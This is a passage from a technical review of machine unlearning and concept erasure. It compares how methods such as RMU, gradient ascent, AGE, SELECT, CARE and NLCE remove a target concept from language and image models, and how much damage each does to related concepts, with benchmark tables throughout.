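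With RMU, the losses were about a hundredth of the size of those with weight divergence regularization, so even a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms. The model with 20% masking also didn't fit the trend, because it did about as well as the most separated ones. Chance differences in training could explain this exception, since the researchers repeated each unlearning run five times but trained only one model at each level of masking.

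Wybitul and colleagues also tested medicine and health, chemistry, and Earth and the environment, which they had left out of both the forget and retain sets. Damage was greater in these adjacent subjects than in distant ones. With weighted gradient ascent, separation still helped, again by a factor of about four. With weight divergence regularization, the models ranked in the expected order, but their margins of error again overlapped. RMU produced no clear order, perhaps because the losses were too small to rank.

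Masking separated biology from adjacent subjects only about two thirds as much as from other subjects. The researchers suspect that articles on medicine or chemistry contain biology that nobody had labeled.

The main caveat, which Wybitul and colleagues state, is that the training may have changed more than entanglement. For example, masking steers biology into one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block. Knowledge concentrated in so few weights might be easier to remove for that reason alone, although the unlearning methods were not given its location. Unlike earlier studies, the experiment rules out differences in the data or the unlearning method. It remains the strongest evidence that sharing inside a model causes damage, but the models were tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have run a similar test on an image generator.

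### Why gradient ascent spreads

In the simple edit, the developer chooses a new output for the target. Gradient ascent has no such destination and only pushes the model away from the old answer. Dolgova and Stich worked out what this does in a linear model that forgets one example. Each step multiplies the error on that example by

1 + 2 × step size × (length of its vector)²

With a vector of length 1 and a step size of 0.05, the forgotten example's error grows by 10% per step and is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. Every other prediction changes by its similarity to the forgotten example times the growth in that error. Squaring this change gives the added error described in the previous section. A kept example with a similarity of 0.8 therefore has 16 times the added error of one with a similarity of 0.2, since 0.64 / 0.04 = 16.

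This matches what happened when the digit classifier forgot the 9s. Random labeling, which trains the model on arbitrary answers for the forgotten examples, produced the same pattern. In theory, the model ends up guessing at random on every forgotten example, and its answers on similar examples drift towards random guesses too.

Many developers try to repair such damage by also training on the retain set, the examples the model is meant to keep. For a linear classifier with random labels, Dolgova and Stich proved that training on all of these examples can restore the correct predictions for them. But the classifier can still mislabel new examples that share features with the forgotten ones.

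### Half the couches

Dolgova and Stich trace this remaining damage to the replacement answers. The best guide to the right answer is a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples, and that model rarely answers at random.

They demonstrated this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by making a classifier forget half of its pictures of couches. A classifier retrained without those pictures still recognized 47% of them, because it had learned about couches from the other half. Training on random labels instead teaches the classifier that a picture of a couch could show anything.

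Their remedy, local teacher distillation, finds the 1,000 kept pictures that the original classifier represents most like the forgotten ones and trains a small second network, the teacher, on those alone. The teacher was not trained on the forgotten pictures, so its predictions for them approximate those of a retrained model. The original classifier then trains on both the kept pictures and the teacher's predictions, which serve as soft labels (sets of probabilities, such as 60% couch and 30% bed). The table shows how often each classifier gave the correct label.

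| Method | Forgotten couches | Kept couches | New couches | All new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Random labels | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| Local teacher | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 70.8% |

Gradient ascent lost a third of the kept couch pictures, while accuracy on all new pictures fell by only 2.5 points. The local teacher did far better on the kept couch pictures, and its results on the forgotten ones were the closest to retraining's. On new couch pictures, random labels matched retraining almost exactly, while the local teacher fell 6.6 points short. But random labels had also removed much less, so this comparison somewhat favors them.

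When Dolgova and Stich trained the teacher on random kept pictures instead of similar ones, it hardly ever recognized a couch. The final classifier then recognized only 20.0% of the forgotten couches and 37.6% of the new ones, so it had forgotten more about couches than it should have. This supports their explanation, because only the replacement answers had changed.

The remedy has limits. When 90% of the couch images were deleted, accuracy on the rest was 75.6%, compared with 98.8% after retraining. The forgotten images were all of one kind, and a more varied set might need several teachers. So far the method has been a remedy only for image classifiers. Making a chatbot forget virology would require a teacher that could answer like a model that had never studied it.

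### Where should the target go?

The choice of replacement also affects how much damage is done in image generators. Bui and colleagues erased one concept from each of their five groups, trying seven replacements for each. Synonyms did the least damage but also removed the concept least effectively. An unrelated concept did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, close relatives preserved other concepts best in all five groups, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck.

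A possible explanation comes from the formula for one layer, in which a neighbor's movement depends on its similarity to the target and on the size of the intended change, v − Wc. Replacing one spaniel with another requires a much smaller change than replacing it with nothing, so every neighbor moves less. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) similarly hypothesizes that editing a fact in a language model distorts the arrangement of related entities in representation space, and that the distortion grows with the distance between the old fact and the new one.

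Ling and colleagues tested direction rather than distance. They compared RA², which pulls activations on unwanted text towards those on harmless text, with a version that pushes them away instead. These are the scores of Zephyr-7B, the small chat model from earlier, where lower is better for the first row only:

| Test | Original | Pulled towards harmless text | Pushed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 63.7% | 29.3% | 29.5% |
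| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| MMLU after a dangerous question | 55.9% | 43.0% | 24.0% |

Both versions removed the target about equally well and left general knowledge almost intact. But when a dangerous question came first, the model that had been pushed away did no better than guessing on the harmless question that followed. The extra question lowered the original model's score by only about two points, so unlearning caused nearly all of the drop.

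The two versions started from the same model and the same data, so differences in entanglement beforehand cannot explain the 19-point gap. A good replacement does not remove the problem, since the better version still scored 13 points below the original. Sharing seems to determine which concepts move, and the replacement strongly influences how much harm the movement does.

### When the forget set contains what should be kept

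Sometimes a model loses a related fact because the data the developer uses for unlearning contains that fact. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style. Sixty professors appeared in all five documents, and each document also had 12 of its own. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on all five and then made it unlearn one. The model should retain facts about the shared professors, because the other four documents also contain them.

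The table shows how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the unwanted document and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

| Method | Only in the unlearned document | In all five | Only in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
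| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |

Retraining gave a clean result, but no other method came close. With gradient ascent, facts shared with the forget set lost 48 points and facts found only in other documents lost 36, so overlap can account for only about 12 of the 48 points. With RMU, both groups lost the same amount, so overlap apparently made no difference. With the task vector, overlap accounts for nearly half of the loss.

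The size of these losses is partly due to the experiment's design. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method once its score on facts from the other four documents had fallen below 70, so every method caused some damage. Comparing the columns is therefore more informative than looking at the drop in any one of them.

Real forget sets also overlap with harmless text, though it is hard to say by how much. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) compared 1,000 documents from the WMDP benchmark's biology forget set with 1,000 from its retain set and found an average overlap of 20.8% for single words and 5.5% for pairs of words. These figures measure shared wording rather than shared facts, and common words probably inflate the first. Still, a variant of RMU was almost ineffective with these sets, which suggests that overlap can prevent forgetting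 as well as cause collateral damage.

Forgetting one fact can damage answers about unrelated facts when the questions are worded similarly. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier research in which answers to questions phrased like those in the forget set were damaged more than answers to questions about related subjects. Making a model forget when the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born could affect its answer about Donald Trump's birth. If so, some apparent damage to related knowledge is really damage to the model's ability to answer a type of question. A developer could check by asking about the same fact in several forms.

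### Were the damaged concepts weak already?

In Bui and colleagues' tests, removing a concept damaged the model's drawings of oboes and bell cotes, whichever replacement the researchers used. Neither similarity to the removed concept nor a bad replacement explains this well. The model had never drawn oboes or bell cotes reliably, so even a small disturbance may have been enough to spoil them.

But weakness cannot explain why damage clusters around the target. The concept of a Clumber spaniel, for example, was not weak before the edit, yet removing the English springer damaged it. Similarity and weakness probably work together. An edit disturbs the concepts closest to the target most, and whether each one breaks depends on how much disturbance it can tolerate. A poorly learned concept could therefore break even if a well-learned one equally similar to the target did not.

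In language models, learning a fact well may not protect it in the same way. The best-connected of the unwanted facts were damaged most after gradient ascent. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because such a fact shares its weights with many others in the forget set, so training disturbs those weights repeatedly. The connections that had helped the model recall the fact would then expose it to more damage.

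## Can training goals protect related concepts?

Training goals can protect related concepts to a considerable extent. A developer who trains a model to avoid a concept must choose what the model should produce instead and which other concepts it should keep. Better choices have sharply reduced the measured damage, often with the model still avoiding the target concept almost as well. But in most of the image tests, the researchers themselves picked which related concepts to test, and in some of those tests they scored the same concepts that the training had protected.

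### One spaniel for another

Bui and colleagues found that training a model to treat "English springer" as "Clumber spaniel" did less harm to other concepts than training it to treat the name as an empty prompt. Using a synonym did the least harm but didn't erase the concept, because a model that treats "garbage truck" as "waste collection vehicle" will keep drawing garbage trucks.

Replacing a concept with a broader category did badly at both protecting related concepts and removing the target. Replacing "English springer" with "dog" still damaged pictures of other dogs. After "garbage truck" was replaced with "truck", the classifier still had garbage truck among its five best guesses for 83% of the pictures, and the equivalent figure was 91% when "French horn" was replaced with "musical instrument horn".

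*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared five kinds of replacement on ten targets, including cats, Pikachu and the Eiffel Tower, using the same erasure method and settings throughout. The table shows how far a score for the presence of each concept fell. The falls look small, probably because such scores stay well above zero even when the concept is missing.

| Replacement | Example for "cat" | Target | Neighbors | Neighbors ÷ target |
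|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.33 |
| Lookalike | tiger | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| Broad or empty | animal | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.20 |
| Sibling | rabbit | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.18 |

Replacing the target concept with an unrelated one did the most damage to related concepts, but also removed the most of the target. Sibling replacements did the least damage relative to how much they removed, though only modestly less than unrelated ones. They also removed more of the target than broad or empty replacements did, with slightly less damage.

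### How AGE searches for a replacement

Choosing a sibling by hand is impractical for hundreds of targets, so Bui and colleagues built AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), which searches for a replacement during training. Let new(x) be the altered model's noise estimate for the prompt x, and old(x) the estimate of a frozen copy of the original model. For a target t and a replacement r, the loss is

loss = |new(t) − old(r)|² + λ × |new(r) − old(r)|²

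The first term measures how far the altered model is from treating the target as the replacement, r. It reaches zero when the altered model responds to "English springer" exactly as the original responds to r. The second term measures the damage to r, so AGE also protects whatever it uses as the replacement. The researchers set λ, the weight on that damage, to 1.

At each of 1,000 training steps, the program first adjusts r to increase the loss, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Increasing the first term steers r away from synonyms, because the original model responds to a synonym and the target in almost the same way. Increasing the second term steers r towards concepts that the erasure is disturbing, which are usually close relatives of the target.

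The first term alone would favor a replacement as different from the target as possible. The second term counteracts this, as does restricting r to blends of the 100 vocabulary entries whose text vectors are closest to the target's. This restriction may account for part of AGE's success.

Bui and colleagues tested AGE by erasing five of ten easily distinguished classes at once. For the five kept classes, the classifier's five best guesses included the right label in 95.6% of pictures with AGE, compared with 97.6% for the original model and 72.8% for MACE. The first guess was right in 73.6% of pictures with AGE, 78.0% with the original model and 47.4% with MACE. AGE removed slightly less than MACE, as the erased classes still appeared among the five best guesses in 4.3% of pictures, compared with 2.4% for MACE.

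AGE protected the kept classes less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their top-five figure fell from 98.2% to 83.4%, still better than ESD's 75.5%. These classes were things like churches and parachutes, so the results show that AGE does little damage to distant concepts. The evidence on close relatives comes from the experiment with hand-picked replacements.

### Protecting the concept at greatest risk

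A developer can also list concepts whose outputs should not change, as UCE allows with its preserve terms, but it is hard to know which concepts to list. Several methods protect only a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or no text at all, in the hope that this will keep all other outputs unchanged.

Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, showed why protecting neutral prompts during training is a weak safeguard for related concepts. Erasing "garbage truck" made the model considerably worse at generating boats, cars and buses, and erasing "nudity" did the same for men and women. The output for neutral prompts hardly changed in either case, so a training term that protects it has little damage to correct.

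Their method, adversarial preservation, looks at every training step for the concept p that the edit is disturbing most:

loss = |new(t) − old(neutral)|² + λ × |new(p) − old(p)|²

The search for p raises the second term, and training then lowers the whole loss. The researchers first let the search use any text vector, but it soon produced plain backgrounds in the target's color. When they restricted it to blends of vocabulary entries, it produced recognizable concepts related to the target.

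On the ten-class test, adversarial preservation kept 79.9% of pictures recognizable by the top-five measure, compared with 66.5% for Concept Ablation, the best of the older methods in the 2024 comparison. It also removed the erased classes almost as well: they remained in 3.9% of pictures, compared with 3.2% for Concept Ablation.

AGE later raised the figure for kept classes to 95.6%. Its main change was to replace the neutral prompt with a concept related to the target, which suggests that the choice of replacement matters at least as much as the choice of protected concept. AGE and adversarial preservation were much closer on painters. Pictures for the kept painters scored 30.5 with AGE and 30.1 with adversarial preservation on how well they matched their prompts, and adversarial preservation removed more of the erased styles.

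### Drawing a boundary with siblings

SELECT, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on their comparison of replacements, chooses both the replacement and the protected concepts before training starts:

1. A language model proposes siblings of the target, which belong to the same category but differ in their defining features.
2. A small model that fills in blanks checks how strongly each sibling brings to mind words associated with the target, such as "wound" and "stain" for blood. The program drops the siblings with the strongest associations.
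3. The program puts each remaining sibling into ordinary prompts in place of the target. A language model's perplexity shows how natural the new sentence is.
4. The most natural sibling becomes the replacement, and the next few become the protected list.

For "cat", the replacement was "dog", and the protected list was raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf. All four steps use only text. Adversarial preservation uses the image model's internals, so it could in principle find an at-risk concept that no language model would propose.

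Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with the erasure method SPEED and tested nine targets, with 200 pictures of each concept. The table gives the average share of pictures in which CLIP recognized the concept.

| Replacement | Target | Synonyms | Neighbors | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| "Ground" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| SELECT | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

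SELECT removed the targets almost completely and still preserved neighbors slightly better than the fixed replacements did. In the test on cats, however, the runs with fixed replacements protected pianos, keyboards, toasters, microphones and projectors, while SELECT protected animals. Because both the replacement and the list of protected concepts differed, it is unclear how much each contributed to the benefit.

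A language model also chose the neighbors used for scoring, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether these differed from the protected ones. If they were the same, the neighbor scores show only that SELECT can keep the concepts it was set to protect. SELECT's advantage disappeared for "pig". Neighbors were recognizable in 85.6% of pictures with SELECT and 87.6% with an empty prompt, which removed the target almost as well (it remained in 1.5% of pictures, against none with SELECT).

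The celebrity test isolates the effect of the replacement better, because every version protected the same 100 people. With SPEED, replacing each of 100 erased celebrities with another celebrity instead of "a person" cut recognition of the erased faces from 24.2% to 12.7%. Recognition of the kept faces went from 89.3% to 88.7%. With MACE, recognition fell from 2.5% to 1.6% for the erased faces and from 79.0% to 76.9% for the kept ones. Sibling replacements therefore improved removal here but did not improve preservation, even though the kept faces being scored were the protected ones.

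For nudity, the replacements were "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and a gardener planting flowers in a park. With SPEED, the number of exposed body parts fell from 75 when the replacement was "a person wearing clothes" to 15 with a gardener. But armpits and bellies made up 26 of the 60 fewer exposures, and a developer who wants the model to keep generating swimmers would count that loss as damage. FID on everyday captions also worsened, from 25.8 to 31.6.

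Sibling replacements have practical drawbacks too. SELECT replaced Spider-Man with Batman, which would not help a company worried about copyright because Batman is also copyrighted. In the published list of celebrity replacements, the actor Lupita Nyong'o replaces about 15 of the 100 people. Somebody who asks for a portrait of one real person may not want a portrait of another, and the substitute may not want to be depicted.

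Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the protected lists can contradict a long list of targets, because one target's sibling may itself be due for erasure. They therefore did not build neighbor lists for celebrities or painters.

### A fuller description of the target

Another approach is to define the target more precisely and rely on that to spare everything else. *Beyond Text Prompts* does this with TICoE, which trains on both text and pictures. A language model first writes varied prompts for the target, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church" for "church". Each training step blends the prompts' text vectors using random weights. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the blend always lies between the original vectors.

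TICoE also uses 200 pictures of the target, made with the original model, and encodes them at several resolutions. It then trains the model away from the target in the same way as ESD. Its loss has no term that protects other concepts. The idea is that a more precise representation of guns will make the model less likely to lose its ability to generate cameras, which people also hold up and point.

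The next table shows how often guns still appeared when the researchers optimized prompts to bring them back. It also shows how often CLIP recognized neighboring concepts after the researchers erased "gun" or "tench" (a freshwater fish). Co-Erasing is an earlier method that also trains on pictures.

| Method | Guns brought back | Phone | Camera | Goldfish | Whale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 98% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
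| UCE | 36% | 94% | 87% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 20% | 80% | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 53% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| TICoE | 2% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 95% |

TICoE did best at both removing the target concept and preserving related ones. Using pictures can't be the only reason, because Co-Erasing also used them and did the most damage to related concepts. A wider range of prompts doesn't explain the result either. When all the methods used the same set of prompts, recognition of cameras stayed at 92% with TICoE but fell to 60% with ESD and 40% with UCE. Describing the target more broadly made the collateral damage worse for ESD and UCE.

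The test set is small. The researchers chose three neighbors for each target and, judging by the percentages, used only about 45 to 65 pictures of each. The result for cameras depends heavily on the settings. It fell from 92% to 71% when the researchers halved the weight of the picture features, and to 75% when they used 100 pictures instead of 200. For all four settings they varied, they chose the value that best preserved cameras, so 92% may be optimistic for a neighbor not used for tuning. Training took 52 minutes, compared with two for UCE and 121 for Co-Erasing.

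### Giving nearby examples more weight in language models

Using a sibling concept, as in the spaniel example, does not transfer easily to facts. The equivalent would be a plausible wrong answer, and DPO, which trained a model to prefer invented facts about a person, had some of the worst results for neighbors in the earlier comparison. Work on language models has instead concentrated on the retain set.

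Developers usually draw retained examples at random, so examples about subjects close to the forget set appear no more often than examples about distant ones. But in the experiment mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues found that unlearning does the most damage on the examples closest to the forget set. They measured the damage by how many words a model's answers shared before and after unlearning.

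Their remedy, adaptive neighborhood sampling, ranks the retained examples from nearest to farthest and draws each with a probability proportional to

weight = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / (α × number of examples))

α is the share of examples that get extra weight, and β is roughly the most extra weight any example can get. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, α is 0.3 and β is 2. The nearest example then has a weight of almost 3, the 150th has a weight of 2, and every example from the 300th onwards has a weight of 1.

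The ranking uses Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the forget set spreads in each direction:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

h is the activation vector of the retained example, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the forget set's vectors. If the forget set has a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, an example 4 units from the mean is at distance 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. Xu and colleagues chose this measure because it separated forget examples from retained ones better than straight-line distance or cosine similarity. That does not prove that it is the best predictor of damage.

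The program computes the distances once, before the main training. In a check on part of the data, they changed by only 1.1% on average during training, and the ranking stayed almost the same.

The sampling is part of KARU, a reinforcement learning method that penalizes only the words that carry the unwanted fact. If the model answers a question about Stephen King's first novel with a full sentence, KARU penalizes only the title, *Carrie*. It also flattens the model's probabilities at the penalized words, so that no single answer stands out.

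Xu and colleagues tested the sampling on Llama 3 8B with RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. As before, the scores measure how much of the correct wording the answers contained. The last column covers prompts written to trick the model into revealing what it should have forgotten.

| Training | Neighbors | Target, all questions | Target, trick prompts |
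|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.6 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| PPO, uniform sampling | 61.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| PPO, nearby examples favored | 67.7 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 65.3 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, nearby examples favored | 71.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

Favoring nearby examples recovered about 6 points on the neighbors, roughly a quarter of the loss. Overall removal hardly changed, but the trick prompts extracted more of the target, especially with PPO. Training on facts close to the target may preserve some ways of retrieving it.

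These neighbor scores are more independent than those in the image papers because Xu and colleagues used the benchmark's questions instead of choosing their own. They did not test the sampling separately on other models. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the full method removed more than RULE, the reinforcement-learning method it builds on, but scored 0.4 to 3.1 points lower on neighbors.

### Does the damage move to unlisted neighbors?

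The main objection to protecting particular concepts is that the damage may move to others. In the previous section's two-dimensional example, protecting one neighboring concept doubled the movement of another on the opposite side of the target.

The 2024 experiments by Bui and colleagues come closest to testing whether protecting one concept shifts damage to others, because the researchers protected a single concept and then scored different ones. When they erased "garbage truck" and protected "road", other concepts survived better than when they protected an empty prompt. Protecting "person" while erasing "nudity" had a similar effect. For "garbage truck", the best results came from finding and protecting the most disturbed concept at each step. In these cases, protecting one concept seems to have helped preserve unlisted concepts rather than damaging them further. But the researchers scored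 only a small set of concepts, using CLIP.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that distant concepts can survive without being on the protected list. SELECT's lists contained only relatives of the target, and random concepts were recognizable in 97.0% of pictures, compared with 94.6% for the fixed replacements, which had random concepts on their protected lists. In language models, giving more weight to nearby examples means training less often on distant ones. With KARU, MMLU accuracy was still 63.5% using PPO and 63.0% using GRPO, compared with 63.3% for the original model, although MMLU can miss a lot of damage.

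Either outcome is algebraically possible, depending on how much an unlisted neighbor has in common with the protected concepts. A long and varied list should therefore be safer than a short one. This fits the earlier finding that unlisted painters barely changed when UCE protected at least 500 others.

These results do not show what happens to unlisted concepts very close to the target. To find out, a researcher could collect 20 neighbors for each target, protect ten chosen at random, and score the other ten. The researcher would then score the same ten in a model that has no protected list but has lost as much of the target. If the unlisted neighbors did worse with the list than without it, protecting some neighbors would have shifted damage to the others.

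## Can the suppression be confined to part of the model?

Developers can only partly confine the suppression. They can make an edit act on a single direction in representation space, one region of the picture, one layer, or weights reserved for the unwanted subject. Each approach has spared some related concepts in tests. But even a small edit can affect related concepts, because they often depend on the same part of the model.

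### Removing one direction

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced AdaVD in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*. It removes the target's direction while the model generates, without changing the weights. In the cross-attention layers, it changes only the values, not the keys. The values determine what each word contributes to the picture.

If v is the value vector of a word in the prompt and t is the target's vector, AdaVD computes

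new v = v − g × (t·v / t·t) × t

When g is 1, this subtracts everything in v that points along t, as in the cat and teapot example. The remainder is perpendicular to t, so mathematicians call the operation an orthogonal projection.

Wang and colleagues found that full projection sometimes removed too much from other prompts. They therefore made g a gate that depends on how similar the word is to the target:

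g = s / (1 + e^(−p × (cosine similarity of t and v − ε)))

When a word's similarity to the target is well below the threshold ε, the gate g is close to 0 and the word passes through almost unchanged. As similarity rises past ε, g approaches its maximum, s, and the setting p determines how abruptly this happens. A gate like this should protect "teapot" when the target is "cat", but "tiger" may be similar enough to "cat" to open it.

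### Removing only what the target doesn't share

Snoopy's vector probably contains features that many cartoon characters share, so removing the whole direction can also change Mickey. CARE, the method from *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, first computes a new direction, d, that contains less of those features:

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

B has one row for each of the M kept concepts (usually six), and I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets is largest in the directions where the kept concepts have the largest components, so its inverse shrinks those parts of t. CARE then does the same subtraction as AdaVD, with d in place of t. The gate still depends on the word's similarity to t.

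The shrinkage parameter, γ, controls how strongly the kept concepts affect the direction. Suppose the first of two coordinates stands for features that cartoon characters share, and the second for features specific to Snoopy. Snoopy is at (0.8, 0.6), and the only kept concept is a character at (1, 0). With γ = 0.5,

d = (0.8 / 1.5, 0.6 / 0.5) = (0.53, 1.2)

This points much more towards the features specific to Snoopy than t does. The table shows the effect of different settings with g = 1, including on a beagle at (0, 1), which is not among the kept concepts.

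| γ | Direction removed (length 1) | Kept character moves | Beagle moves | Length left of Snoopy's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.41, 0.91) | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | (0.22, 0.98) | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Close to 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When γ is very large, CARE is the same as AdaVD. When γ is close to 0, the kept character doesn't move, and Snoopy's vector becomes (0.8, 0), which contains only shared features. But the beagle moves further than it would with AdaVD. Protecting one neighbor can therefore increase the damage to another, as with the linear edits discussed earlier, although the gate might protect the beagle.

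### How well does CARE work?

The CARE paper repeats the Snoopy test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and copies the other methods' scores from AdaVD's evaluation. In the table, "match" is the CLIP score between the pictures and their prompts, which should fall for Snoopy and stay the same for the other characters. As before, FID measures how far a character's pictures moved from the original model's.

| Method | Snoopy match | Mickey match | Mickey FID | SpongeBob match | SpongeBob FID |
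|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.5 | 26.5 | – | 27.3 | – |
| MACE | 20.8 | 23.0 | 118.0 | 23.3 | 111.9 |
| SPM | 23.9 | 26.6 | 33.1 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 26.5 | 5.7 | 27.3 | 8.6 |
| CARE | 19.4 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 22.7 | 7.4 |

AdaVD removed Snoopy about as well as MACE did and changed the other characters far less. CARE had better FIDs than AdaVD and removed Snoopy more effectively. But CARE lowered the match for SpongeBob by 4.6 points, slightly more than MACE did, while AdaVD left it unchanged.

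The CARE paper treats the match scores of kept concepts as secondary, but they are hard to reconcile with the FIDs. If the new SpongeBob pictures are almost the same as the old ones, as the FIDs suggest, they should match their prompts almost as well. The score also returned to 27.2 when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, although a larger edit should not do less damage. One of the measurements may be wrong, so CARE's advantage over AdaVD on characters is uncertain until someone checks the pictures.

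The results for celebrities don't have this problem. After CARE erased Bruce Lee, Tom Cruise's FID was 5.9, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD, and his match score did not fall. CARE also removed Bruce Lee more thoroughly than AdaVD did. It was worse than AdaVD at separating Melania Trump from Anne Hathaway, whose FID was 6.9 with CARE and 6.5 with AdaVD.

Removal changed abruptly with γ in the developers' tests, although they describe γ as a way to adjust the balance between removal and preservation. The match for Bruce Lee was 30.0 at γ = 0.1, almost as high as in the original model. It fell to 17.2 at 0.2, and raising γ to 1 hardly changed it. Melania Trump's score changed in a similar way. Anyone setting γ would need to check removal at each value, because a slightly lower one can undo nearly all of the suppression.

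The choice of kept concepts also affects the results. When the developers replaced their standard set with faces related to Bruce Lee, the target, his match rose from 17.2 to 22.9, and Tom Cruise's FID worsened from 6.5 to 10.0. They explain that kept concepts too close to the target cause CARE to protect some of the target's own features. That accounts for the weaker removal but not the greater change to Tom Cruise. In the previous section's training methods, by contrast, closely related concepts were often useful ones to keep.

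CARE is cheap to try. Computing the direction takes 1.2 seconds, and each picture takes 0.7% longer to generate.

### Adding directions without touching what should stay

Removing one direction may not block everything that leads a model to the target. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, give the example of a model that no longer imitates Van Gogh when a prompt names him but still does when asked for "Starry Night". Their method learns the target from an example picture as well as from words, and removes several directions from the text vectors.

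Removing more directions puts more neighbors at risk. PARSE, the method Saha, Anguluri and Gaur built on their ranking of words by how they steer the image, adds directions only under certain conditions:

1. The program divides the model's vocabulary into words that produce the target and words to retain.
2. It subtracts from the target's directions everything that the retained words' directions can account for. It then removes what is left from the cross-attention values.
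3. It searches for an artificial word, a vector that matches no real word, that brings the target back.
4. It scales that word's value vector to length 1 and subtracts whatever it shares with the retained words and with the directions already removed. If the remainder is longer than 0.6, the program adds it to the directions to remove and repeats the search, up to five times in all.

With a limit of 0.6, PARSE leaves some artificial words unblocked. If an artificial word overlaps only with the retained words, and its cosine similarity to their space is 0.8, the remainder is exactly 0.6, so PARSE doesn't block it or any word that overlaps with them more. A user who found such a word could still bring the target back, but blocking it might damage concepts worth keeping.

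PARSE resists this kind of attack well. After AdaVD erased "garbage truck", an attack that optimizes artificial words brought garbage trucks back 95% of the time. The same attack succeeded 9% of the time against PARSE, or 13% if PARSE skipped the last two steps. PARSE's FID on everyday captions was 14.42, close to the original model's 14.23.

There is much less evidence about neighboring concepts. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur show an example in which a tow truck survives when PARSE erases "garbage truck", but not when several other methods do. They also report better average preservation across the roughly 40,000 words retained for each target. Most of those words have little to do with the target, so the average could hide serious damage to a few close neighbors.

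PARSE can't protect all of those words exactly, either. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents each word of a prompt with 768 numbers, so a layer's value vectors have at most 768 independent directions. Tens of thousands of words would almost certainly use all of them, leaving none to remove. The program must therefore protect a smaller summary of the retained words, and a neighbor that the summary represents poorly could still be damaged.

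### Erasing only part of the picture

If a prompt asks for two people and the developer has suppressed one of them, the model should still draw the other. GLoCE, an earlier method, tries to do this by acting only where the target appears in the picture. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that this is not enough to protect related concepts. After GLoCE suppressed one breed of dog, the model also drew other breeds worse.

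Their own method, NLCE, begins by changing the keys and values throughout the picture. It finds neighbors among Wikipedia titles, drops abstract or obscure ones, and ranks the rest by their visual similarity to the target. It then weakens the target's directions and puts back part of what the neighbors also use:

new vector = v − β × (part of v along the target) + γ × (what the neighbors share with that part)

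In the Snoopy example, with both settings at 1 and the character at (1, 0) as the only neighbor, Snoopy's vector becomes (0.8, 0). The neighbor moves by 0.48, compared with 0.80 under full projection. (This γ is not CARE's shrinkage parameter.)

The two remaining stages act on regions of the picture. At each step of generation, the program runs the network once to find which areas still respond to traces of the target. It then runs the network again with the target's influence on those areas reduced, and sets the network's internal features to zero wherever the response is strong.

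Shi and colleagues tested NLCE on dog breeds, a hard case because every breed the model should keep is closely related to the erased ones. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the right breed after each method had erased ten breeds.

| Method | Erased breeds | Kept breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| UCE | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| ESD (cross-attention only) | 24.8% | 35.6% |
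| NLCE | 26.8% | 91.9% |
| AdaVD | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| GLoCE | 78.0% | 78.3% |

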